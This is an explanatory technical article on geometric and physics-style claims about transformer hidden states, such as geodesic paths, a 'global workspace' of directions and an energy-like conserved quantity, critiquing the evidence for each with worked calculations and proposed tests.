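# Geometric and physics-like structure inside transformer language models

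## Hidden states, paths, and how a claim about their geometry is tested

A transformer language model reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Along the way, it repeatedly updates long lists of numbers. The lists all have the same length, so each can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. One can then ask how far apart the points lie, whether a sequence of them bends, and whether the points for related words form a shape. Researchers have given many answers, a good number of them from physics. Some say the points travel along shortest paths or conserve something like energy. Others say they attract one another like particles, or sit on circles, helices or simplices (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives).

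Some of these descriptions have passed rigorous tests. Others fit almost any set of points in a space with so many dimensions, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart from a picture.

### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. The width d is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. From there the vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer computes a correction and adds it:

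x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the token's hidden state, the vector the model holds for it after l layers, and f is what the layer computes. The vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. The formula doesn't show that f changes from one layer to the next, because each layer has its own learned weights, or that f for one token also depends on the hidden states of the tokens before it.

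That dependence comes from attention, the first of the two blocks in a layer. The attention block multiplies each hidden state by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. For token t, it scores every token s up to and including t by taking the dot product q(t)·k(s) and dividing it by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key. It exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. This is how information about "France" can reach the position of "is" in "The capital of France is". A layer runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward block comes next and treats every token separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry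 (often by setting negative entries to zero or close to it), and a second matrix brings the result back to d numbers.

A normalization step rescales the hidden state to a standard length before it enters either block. Doubling the length of a hidden state therefore doesn't change the next block's input or the correction it adds, but the correction turns the state by only about half the angle.

After the last layer, the model scores each token i in its vocabulary by taking the dot product u(i)·h of the hidden state h and a stored "unembedding" vector u(i). It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The earlier computation can therefore affect the prediction only through the dot products of h with this fixed set of vectors.

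### Two kinds of path

A transformer processing a text of n tokens produces a grid of hidden states, with one column per token and one row per layer. A "trajectory" in this grid can mean either a path across layers, which follows one token from the first layer to the last, or a path across tokens, which stays at one layer and moves through the text token by token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes depth and token position as a transformer's "two time dimensions". Papers on geometry confuse the two fairly often.

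Along layers, each hidden state is the previous state plus a correction, so the architecture gives the path some continuity whatever the weights are. Paths along tokens have no such guarantee. The state at "France" is not the state at "of" plus a correction, and neighbouring words can have very different states. A smooth path across tokens would therefore be more surprising than a smooth path across layers. In physics, laws of motion usually stay the same from one moment to the next. A model's weights stay the same from token to token but change from layer to layer, which matters to anyone looking for similar laws in these paths.

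Many physical analogies start from the residual update because it looks like a step of Euler's method, which approximates solutions to a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) by taking many small steps. If depth is treated as time, the forward pass becomes a flow. The analogy is suggestive but loose, since nothing forces the residual updates to be small.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, a typical study of paths across layers, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's state twice per layer, which gives 64 points per path. The length of a step, ‖x(l+1) − x(l)‖, stayed roughly constant at first and grew most steeply in the last third of the model. When they compressed the states to two dimensions, the average path curved. They also plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates against its rate of change across layers, and the resulting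 curves went around 10.74 times on average.

### Manifold, metric, geodesic

We need a few terms to say that a path curves or is the shortest available, and the Earth's surface can illustrate all of them. A manifold is a space that looks flat when viewed closely enough. The Earth's surface is a manifold, so a street map of a town can ignore the curvature. A metric is a rule that assigns lengths to small steps. On a globe of radius R, a small step of a radians north and b radians east at latitude φ has squared length R²(a² + b²cos²φ). The factor cos²φ accounts for the shrinking of a degree of longitude toward the poles.

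A geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest under the metric. On a globe, the geodesics are the great circles. New York and Madrid both lie near 40.5 degrees north, and on a common wall map the straight line between them runs due east along the parallel for about 5,940 kilometres. The great circle between them reaches about 46 degrees north and is some 170 kilometres shorter, and it looks bent on the map only because the map distorts lengths.

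Curvature can describe a path or the space containing it. A path can bend within the space around it, and for a sequence of hidden states, the turning angle between successive steps measures this bend. The space itself can also be curved, which can be detected from measurements within it. For example, on the Earth's surface, a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter-turn apart has three right angles, so its angles add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 degrees of a flat triangle.

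Whether a path through hidden states is a geodesic depends on the metric. Under the Euclidean metric, geodesics are straight lines. An equally legitimate metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, so two distant states that lead to the same predictions count as close. Any smooth curve that does not cross itself is a geodesic under some metric, so the claim that hidden states follow geodesics is uninformative until its proponent has fixed the metric on other grounds.

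### Directions, dictionaries and the workspace

Most interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside these models, works with a simpler geometry. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a concept as a direction: there is a vector for "is written in French", and the hidden state extends further along it the more the concept applies. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set this out as a sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the value of a feature and each w its direction. (Not every concept fits a straight line. The days of the week, for one, can lie on a circle.)

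A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but models appear to represent many more concepts than that. This is called superposition, and it works because few concepts apply at any one moment. Suppose two nonnegative features that are rarely active together share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h then gives f₁ and the positive part of −h gives f₂, unless both are active. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery by such a nonlinear readout approaches perfection as the features get rarer, while no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of each. The drawback of superposition is interference, which means that a readout along one direction picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

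To find the direction for a known property, one trains a probe, a simple predictor that reads the property off hidden states. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told which properties to look for. It is a second network that approximates a hidden state x as a sum x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … over a large dictionary of learned directions d. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as x has dimensions, but nearly all the coefficients z are zero on any one input. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), the reconstruction error plus a penalty that discourages using many directions at once.

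Researchers hope that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns are the ones that make up the hidden states. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were common and most were rare, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. On real hidden states, dictionaries with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. One of the constrained versions required only a cosine of 0.8 with the random starting direction, so a unit vector could still have a learned component of length 0.6. The results therefore don't show that random directions do just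 as well in general. Still, these scores clearly can't be relied on, as they had been, to establish that the learned directions are the ones that make up the hidden states.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a study of directions in the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses the Jacobian matrix, which describes how a small change in a middle-layer hidden state changes the final-layer states at that position and later ones. They averaged this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts, then combined it with the unembedding vectors to get one direction per vocabulary token. Moving a hidden state along a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token now or later. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were active at a typical position, and together they never accounted for more than 10 percent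 of the variance of the hidden states.

That small share strongly affects the model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model that is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8, and partway through the layers the direction for "spider" is active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. In a larger experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into the part that the lens directions can express, about 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part, rescaled to the same size as the large one, put the substitute concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

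*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares this set of directions to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallels but note that the brain's workspace sustains itself through recurrent loops, which the language model largely lacks. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that the space exists, is less convinced of all the finer claims about its structure, and leaves the analogy with the brain to others. His assessment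 seems about right, since the swaps are strong evidence for a small set of influential directions whether or not the analogy holds.

These influential directions can carry so little variance because the lens does not select for it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions according to the product of three factors: how strongly a push along the direction affects the final layer, how steady that effect is across later tokens, and how consistent it is across contexts. The paper also proves that a direction picked out this way can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. A method that looks only for the directions of greatest variance could therefore miss the workspace entirely.

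### Why high-dimensional space misleads

Intuition from three dimensions is misleading in 768, where two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second to length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 768 that is 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees give or take about 2. The spread would be 39 degrees in three dimensions, and it is less than 1 degree at the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

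Directions in a high-dimensional space can be nearly perpendicular without being arranged that way, which helps make superposition practical. A right angle between two concepts is therefore not a discovery by itself. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports for eighteen models that the unembedding vector of the predicted token is almost perpendicular to the main axes of variation among hidden states, but an arbitrary vector would be too in thousands of dimensions. Guda's interventions are more informative. Disturbing the low-variance directions that contribute little to the next token still damaged the model's text, so the model was using those directions.

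Random paths also have typical turning angles. If each step points in an independent random direction, the path turns by about 90 degrees at each point. If the points are random and unrelated, it turns by about 120 degrees, because each step away from a point partly undoes the step that led to it. The lengths of random vectors and the distances between them vary little. A vector of 768 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1 has length 27.7, give or take 0.7, and two such vectors lie 39 apart, give or take 1. Random points therefore sit in a thin shell around the origin, and any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle, which matters when interpreting a finding that random concepts form simplices.

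Real hidden states tend to spread much more in some directions than in others. Ostrow and colleagues note that a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which is one reason they reject an earlier derivation of the lens that assumed bell-shaped data. Such coordinates can dominate both angles and distances. If two otherwise unrelated vectors of 768 coordinates share the value 100 in one coordinate and have values of size 1 elsewhere, the angle between them drops from 90 degrees to 22. If that coordinate is instead 80 in one vector and 120 in the other, it alone supplies half of the squared distance between them. An analyst who doesn't check for such coordinates may mistake the effect of one coordinate for the geometry of the whole hidden state.

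Most of the pictures in this field come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path of pure noise in which every step is independent of the one before. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any path with far more dimensions than steps. For long walks, the k-th component captures a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second. The position at step t of n along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components shows a clean parabola.

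A walk that turns by about 90 degrees at every step appears as a smooth arc when plotted in the two dimensions that hold three quarters of its variance. A path of a few dozen layers through 4,096 dimensions seems likely to produce this effect, although real hidden states are spread unevenly, which makes the effective number of dimensions smaller. An arc is therefore not evidence that the path itself is smooth, though this doesn't prove that any given arc is an artefact.

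### Five tests

A null model is artificial data that lacks the proposed structure but shares the real data's ordinary properties, such as its step sizes and continuity. Studies go wrong when their null model doesn't preserve these properties. Fernando and Guitchounts found 10.74 rotations in the real data and about zero after shuffling the order of the layers, but shuffling also destroys continuity. In a plot of any quantity against its own rate of change, the point moves right when it is above the horizontal axis and left when it is below, so even a quantity that only wanders will circle, always clockwise. A random walk would have been a stricter test because it preserves continuity.

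A random-weight control repeats the measurement on an untrained model of the same architecture. Any structure found there doesn't come from learning. It may come from the residual connection, which makes neighbouring layers similar in any model, or from repeated words in the text. Most of the interesting claims need to pass this control, but passing it doesn't establish any particular claim, because training changes many things at once and a proposed law could reflect any of them.

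Testing predictions on unseen data guards against descriptions flexible enough to fit anything. In 768 dimensions, for example, a linear probe can separate any 769 points in general position into two groups, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on the data used for fitting can be meaningless. A curve or metric with many adjustable parameters has the same problem and should be fitted on some texts and tested on others. It is even better to derive the shape from theory before looking at the data.

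Intervention tests whether the structure affects what the model does. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from its mere presence in the hidden state to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom. Stronger claims require changing the hidden state and observing the output. These experiments need a control, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the model. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, compared removing lens directions with removing random ones. The changed state should also be one the model might plausibly reach. Fernando and Guitchounts also moved hidden states to points on a two-dimensional grid and tracked where they went next, but they concede that the response to such jumps may not carry over to subtler changes.

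The remaining test compares a description with a rival, preferably a simpler one, such as a straight line instead of a geodesic, or a random walk with a steady drift instead of an elaborate flow. A description can beat noise and predict new data yet still do no better than a simpler one. Gurnee and colleagues compared their method with the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding vectors directly to a middle layer, without the Jacobian. The two agree closely in the last several layers, and the logit lens recovers much of the same workspace-like structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. The case for a small set of influential directions therefore does not depend on the Jacobian, which mainly helps in the earlier layers.

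## Paths across layers as geodesics

In general relativity, mass curves spacetime and a freely moving body, such as a planet orbiting the Sun, follows a geodesic, so its path bends although no force acts on it. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) applies this picture to the path of a token across layers. The token's hidden state changes direction from layer to layer, and the paper attributes this bending to a curved space. It also gives formulas for the metric and the equation of motion, so the proposal can be checked.

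### The mapping

Besides a metric, curved space needs a connection, which specifies how to carry a vector from one point to a neighbouring one without turning it. The coefficients of the connection, written Γ and called Christoffel symbols, depend on how quickly the metric changes from place to place. They appear in the geodesic equation, here with repeated indices summed:

d²xᵏ/dt² + Γᵏᵢⱼ (dxⁱ/dt)(dxʲ/dt) = 0

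The first term is the acceleration, and the second contains products of velocities. In flat space with ordinary coordinates, Γ is zero, so the acceleration is also zero and the body moves in a straight line at constant speed.

Di Sipio and colleagues match parts of a transformer to concepts from general relativity. Their metric is the table of query-key products, g(i,j) = q(i)·k(j), from which attention computes its weights. Their connection is attention, because the attention weights, together with the value and output matrices, determine what moves from token j to token i. Each layer is one step in time, and the path through the layers approximates a geodesic. They extend the analogy to training, where the data correspond to mass. They acknowledge that, unlike in general relativity, where matter and geometry keep acting on each other, a trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes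 a text.

### Problems in the derivation

The query-key table differs from an ordinary metric in two ways. It isn't symmetric, because the score from "bank" to "river" generally differs from the score from "river" to "bank", so a distance would depend on which end one started from. The squared length of a step also isn't guaranteed to be positive. The paper acknowledges both points and offers the table as a computational analogue of a metric. The lack of positivity need not be a problem, since the metric of spacetime also gives some steps a negative squared length. But the asymmetry is a problem for the standard formula for Γ, which assumes a symmetric metric.

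A more basic problem is that the indices of a metric number the coordinates of the space, while the indices here number tokens. A ten-token sentence gives a 10 by 10 table, whereas a metric on the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT base would have to be 768 by 768. Multiplying the query weight matrix by the transposed key weight matrix does give a matrix of that size. But within a layer this matrix is the same at every point of the space, and a constant metric is flat, so its geodesics are straight lines. Any curvature would have to come from changes between layers.

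The paper gets a nonzero Γ by differentiating the token table instead, but its formula then requires the table's inverse. Each attention head in BERT base uses queries and keys of 64 coordinates, so the table for a text of more than 64 tokens has no inverse. The paper's first experiment uses a 69-word paragraph, which is over this limit.

The equation of motion raises a different difficulty. Attention updates a hidden state by

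xᵢ(l+1) − xᵢ(l) = Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ xⱼ(l)

where Γᵢⱼ now stands for the attention weight multiplied by the value and output matrices. The left side is a velocity, so the positions of the tokens fix the velocity. A geodesic equation fixes only the acceleration and leaves the starting velocity free, which is why great circles leave Madrid in every direction. A transformer has no such freedom. Once the hidden states at one layer are known, the next step follows.

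The paper introduces acceleration by assuming that Γ barely changes between neighbouring layers. Subtracting one layer's update from the next then makes the acceleration proportional to the velocity, whereas in a geodesic it has to be quadratic in the velocity. A body moving twice as fast needs four times the acceleration to stay on the same curve. The quadratic term supplies this, so an aircraft can fly the same great circle at any speed. A term proportional to velocity behaves more like friction or a magnetic force, where the route depends on the speed. The paper's appendix does contain a version with products of velocities, but it comes from inserting the proposed metric into the geodesic equation, not from what a transformer computes.

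The update also leaves out the feed-forward block, which holds about two thirds of the weights in a BERT layer and helps produce every path in the experiments. So the derivation gives no reason to expect geodesics. Trained models might follow them anyway, but that would have to be measured.

### What the length-to-chord ratio measures

Di Sipio and colleagues report results for twelve encoders, BERT and its relatives, in which each token attends to the words on both sides. They took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and recorded its path across layers. They measured the path's turning angles and its length-to-chord ratio R, which is the total length of the steps divided by the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last. A straight path has R = 1. For comparison, they generated 1,000 artificial paths per word with the same step lengths but random directions. BERT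 base had an average R of 5.29, compared with 3.42 for the artificial paths.

The value for random paths follows from a short calculation. The displacement from start to finish is the sum of the steps, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N, and its squared length is

Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + 2 Σ Δᵢ·Δⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different steps. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the dot products nearly vanish. If each of the N steps has length s, the distance covered is about s√N while the path is Ns long, which gives R ≈ √N. Twelve steps give 3.46. Unequal steps pull the value down slightly, hence the 3.42.

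| Model | Steps | √N | R, random directions | R, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 3.29 |
| BERT base | 12 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 5.29 |
| DeBERTa base | 12 | 3.46 | 2.63 | 2.71 |
| BERT large | 24 | 4.90 | 4.72 | 10.07 |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 4.90 | 4.62 | 5.05 |

With the step lengths fixed, R can rise above the random value only if the dot products sum to a negative number, which means some steps partly cancel others. In BERT base, this cancellation brings the two ends of the path about a third closer together than they would be with random directions.

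Cancellation can make R large even in flat space, as when a person walks down a straight street and most of the way back. A shortest path on a simple curved surface would not be expected to have a large R. On a sphere, the shortest route between two points has an R of at most π/2, or about 1.57, which it reaches when the points are opposite each other.

BERT's architecture suggests a more mundane explanation. BERT normalizes each hidden state after adding a correction to it, so the states keep roughly the same length and can't drift away as a random walk does. If each layer kept 82.5 percent of the previous hidden state and added a random vector just long enough to restore the original length, a path of twelve steps would have R = 5.29 and turn by about 95 degrees at each layer. The turning angles in BERT base are similar, with all but 45 of 1,100 between 80 and 100 degrees. Because 82.5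 percent was chosen to give R = 5.29, matching that ratio is not evidence that BERT works this way. But the calculation shows that random changes to states of fixed length can produce the reported ratio without a curved metric or any learning.

The angle counts also don't establish curvature. The paper calls angles below 80 degrees flat and angles above 100 degrees sharp, and it treats an excess of either over the random paths as a sign of curvature. But a perfectly straight path has a turning angle of zero at every layer, so it would have the highest possible count of flat angles. The counts do show that the steps are not randomly directed. BERT large had 527 flat and 106 sharp angles out of 2,300, while random directions produced essentially none.

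The result for R is also less uniform than the paper suggests. The statistical appendix includes a thirteenth model, the small DeBERTaV3, whose R on the 100 sentences was 0.10 below the random value, with a p-value of 1.00, although the accompanying text gives p-values below 0.005 in all cases. The study also has no random-weight control, so even an R clearly above the random value could come from the architecture rather than training.

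### The "river bank" experiment

During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers compared the positions of stars near the Sun with their usual ones and found that the Sun's gravity had deflected the starlight. Di Sipio and colleagues modeled an experiment on this, with an ambiguous word as the light ray and a disambiguating word as the mass. They wrote 50 triples of sentences. In one triple, the full sentence is "They went to the river bank yesterday", the second version drops "river", and the control drops "yesterday". If "river" bends the path of "bank", removing it should change that path more than removing "yesterday" does.

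In every model listed, dropping "river" changed the path of "bank" more than dropping "yesterday" did. In BERT base, the path moved by an average distance of 10.22 per layer without "river" and 4.47 without "yesterday". The turning angles changed by an average of 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. These figures are probably in radians, which would make the larger change about 3 degrees. The turning angles of two unrelated random walks in 768 dimensions would differ by 0.04 radians.

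The control doesn't isolate the effect of meaning. Removing "yesterday", which follows "bank", leaves "bank" in place, but removing "river" shifts it one position to the left. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's initial vector, so the paths of "bank" with and without "river" start from different points whatever "river" means. "River" also modifies "bank", while "yesterday" modifies the verb. A better comparison would keep position and grammar the same by replacing "river" with "muddy", which preserves the sense of "bank", and with "savings", which changes it.

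Even a perfect control would establish only that context changes a word's path, which attention is designed to do. Separation between paths does not show that they are curved, because two straight paths to different destinations also separate. The eclipse tested general relativity because the theory predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian value. The transformer version does not predict an amount of bending. It also measures every distance and angle with the Euclidean dot product, so the query-key metric does not affect the result.

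### Training makes the paths of larger models straighter

Most current language models are decoders, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured paths in more than 30 of them, using 1,200 benchmark prompts. Their line-shape score is the length-to-chord ratio after every step is rescaled to length 1, so that a few long steps can't dominate. A straight line scores 1. The score averaged 6.54 in models with random weights and 4.25 in trained ones. Many of these models have 32 layers, for which a random walk would score about 5.7. The paths therefore start out roughly like random walks and become noticeably straighter with training, though they remain far from straight.

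This seems at odds with the encoders, whose steps cancel more than random ones do. Normalization probably explains part of the difference. Most decoders normalize only the input to each block, so the residual stream can grow and a path can keep going in one direction. The baselines also differ, since one uses random directions and the other an untrained model.

Aubry and colleagues connect the straightening to a similarity between layers. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian of its correction, then found the input directions that the layer amplifies most and the output directions it sends them to. These directions largely agree from layer to layer in trained models but not in untrained ones, and they call this agreement coupling. Coupling accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores across models, more than parameter count, depth or width. Coupling and benchmark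 scores both rise during training, so this correlation doesn't show that coupling makes a model better.

Coupling does offer a simple account of the paths. Suppose every layer applied the same linear map, and the hidden state started out along a direction that the map stretches by a factor of 1 + s. After l layers the state would be

x(l) = (1 + s)ˡ x(0)

The path would be a straight line with exponentially growing steps. If the hidden state grew by 10 percent per layer, it would be 21 times its original length after 32 layers. The authors found roughly this kind of growth in most of the trained models, whereas steps in the untrained ones were nearly equal in length. Training thus makes the paths straighter and their spacing less even. The derivation assumes identical layers and a well-chosen starting direction, neither of which holds exactly, and the authors don't expect perfectly straight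 lines. Still, it explains both measured trends without requiring curved space.

### Bending that varies with the prompt

The path bends more for some kinds of prompt than for others. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran 150 short prompts through three small decoders (GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5). The mean turning angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for multi-step reasoning and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for small variations in wording, with analogies in between. In models with random weights, the differences between the kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians, so training contributes to them.

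Whether reasoning causes the bending is less clear. Most of the paths come from longer prompts, for which the authors averaged the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer. For single-word concepts, they used only the final content token. The kinds of prompt can therefore differ in how the path was constructed, as well as in length and vocabulary. A fair comparison would match easy and hard prompts on all of these. The authors call their findings observational and leave interventions to later work.

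They also compared ambiguous words in two contexts, such as "bank" after "river" and after "savings". In GPT-2, the distance between the two versions grew 5.6-fold from the first layer to the last, compared with 1.1-fold for unambiguous words in matched sentences. This comparison is closer to the control that the eclipse experiment lacked. However, the figure caption for this result gives a different ratio and describes it as coming from "mock data", so the numbers need independent confirmation.

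Pandey and colleagues take straight lines as the standard, so they describe a path with little bending as close to a geodesic. Di Sipio and colleagues treat strong bending as evidence that hidden states follow geodesics in a curved space. Both readings are possible because neither study used an independently justified metric to define what counts as straight.

### Whether the tokens lie on a manifold

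Talk of a "semantic manifold" also assumes that the vectors a model uses lie on a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this for token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before the first layer. Their test counts the tokens within a distance r of a chosen token. On a flat sheet the count grows as r², and on a k-dimensional manifold as rᵏ, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should be a line of slope k. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

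Another test used a looser assumption, a "fiber bundle", under which the slope can fall as r increases but cannot rise. A fiber bundle generalizes a narrow strip of paper, which looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1.

At a threshold of p = 0.001, the manifold assumption failed at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B. The looser assumption failed at 19 tokens in GPT-2, 3 in Mistral, 1 in Llemma and none in Pythia.

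These counts are small. If the p-values were uncorrected, about 50 of the 50,257 tokens would fall below 0.001 by chance. Robinson and colleagues say that their reported values account for multiple testing, and the interpretation of the counts depends on that correction. The strongest rejections hold without it, because the smallest p-value in each of the four models stays below 0.01 when multiplied by the number of tokens. One real violation is enough to refute the claim that all the embeddings lie on a single smooth manifold of limited curvature.

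That last qualification matters because the test can't distinguish a sharp point from a very tightly curved surface. The authors set the limit on curvature by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Either a sharp point or tight curvature would be a problem for geodesic distances between tokens, which the authors warn may be unstable and unrelated to differences in meaning.

The result doesn't rule out curved paths across layers, because it concerns only a fixed set of input vectors, and hidden states in later layers may be arranged differently. The full space of 768 or 4,096 dimensions is also a manifold however the tokens are arranged in it, and one can define a curved metric on all of it. The claim that the tokens themselves form a smooth surface is separate, and the evidence for it is poor.

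### What a real test would need

To test the geodesic claim, researchers would need a metric fixed in advance, either derived from the model's weights or fitted on separate texts. For a new text, they would compute the geodesic from the first two hidden states, which supply a starting point and a direction. They would then check whether it predicts the later hidden states better than a straight line does. Di Sipio and colleagues could have run a similar test, since their equation predicts the acceleration at every layer from only weights and hidden states, but they did not evaluate the equation in their experiments.

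*Curved Inference* (2025) uses a metric that meets the first requirement. It measures a step by how much the step changes the scores of all the vocabulary tokens. The metric is G = UᵀU, where U is the matrix of unembedding vectors, so it is fixed before anyone records a path. But G is the same everywhere in the space, which makes it flat. Its geodesics are therefore straight lines, so it can be used to detect that a path bends, but no bent path is a geodesic under it. A metric based on output probabilities varies from place to place and would be a better candidate.

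*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) shows that a different property can be predicted on unseen paths. For each hidden state along a path, this property is the number of final states from other texts that lie closer to it than the final state of its own text. Distributions fitted only to final states predicted the average of this number along held-out paths more accurately than a baseline that spreads the final states evenly over a sphere.

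A straight line is the easiest baseline for a geodesic to beat. In decoders, the geodesic should also outperform the repeated linear map of Aubry and colleagues, which already predicts steps that grow with depth.

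## Conservation of an energy-like quantity from token to token

A pendulum's kinetic energy rises as it swings down and falls as it swings up, while its potential energy does the opposite, so their sum barely changes. Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum–Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*, report a similar law for language models. They track the model's hidden state from token to token at the last layer, so the same weights apply at every step. The work came out of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a weekend hackathon for physicists in July 2025, and appeared about two weeks later. Its lead authors work at AE Studio, a software company with an AI alignment team.

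### Velocity, point perplexity and energy

Let h(t) be the final hidden state at token t. The velocity is the change since the previous token, v(t) = h(t) − h(t−1). The point perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually appears, so a token with probability 0.25 has a point perplexity of 4. The energy and its logarithm are

E = ½‖v‖² × 1/p

H = ln E = K + V, with K = ln(½‖v‖²) and V = −ln p

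If ½‖v‖² is 1,000 and p is 0.25, then E is 4,000 and H is 8.3.

Tomaz and colleagues first added the two energies, as in mechanics, using the sum ½‖v‖² − ln p. But the velocity term runs into the thousands while −ln p rarely exceeds 10, and the total often varied by more than 50 percent. They switched to adding the logarithms of the energies, which amounts to multiplying the energies themselves.

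The paper compared ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, to random-weight versions of the same models. Each model continued 100 Wikipedia texts by 100 tokens. The paper measured constancy by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median was 9.4 percent in the trained models and 2.2 percent in the random ones, and the paper concluded that transformers approximately conserve energy.

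### What the percentages describe

These percentages belong to H, although the text attributes them to E. The caption of the results table defines energy as K + V, and the averages in the table lie between 7 and 16, whereas E would be in the thousands. The difference is large, since the paper's range of 7 to 9 for H in trained models corresponds to a sevenfold range in E, from about 1,100 to 8,100.

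One appendix multiplies 9.4 percent by an average of 9 to get a typical fluctuation in H of 0.85. Raising H by 0.85 multiplies E by 2.3. If H followed a bell curve, the coefficient of variation of E would be about 100 percent in trained models and 34 percent in random ones. So in trained models, E is conserved no better than the ordinary sum the authors rejected.

The table below converts one standard deviation of H into a factor by which E changes.

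| Model | Variation of H, trained | Variation of H, random | Factor in E, trained | Factor in E, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7.3% | 1.7% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5% | 2.0% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 11.0% | 1.8% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12.9% | 22.1% | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.8% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.5 |

A percentage variation in a logarithm also depends on the choice of units. If we recorded every hidden state in units a thousand times smaller, H would rise by 13.8 everywhere and its fluctuations would stay the same size, but the percentage variation would fall from 9.4 to 3.7 percent. A higher average H also lowers the percentage for random models, where the average is typically about 15, compared with 9 in trained models.

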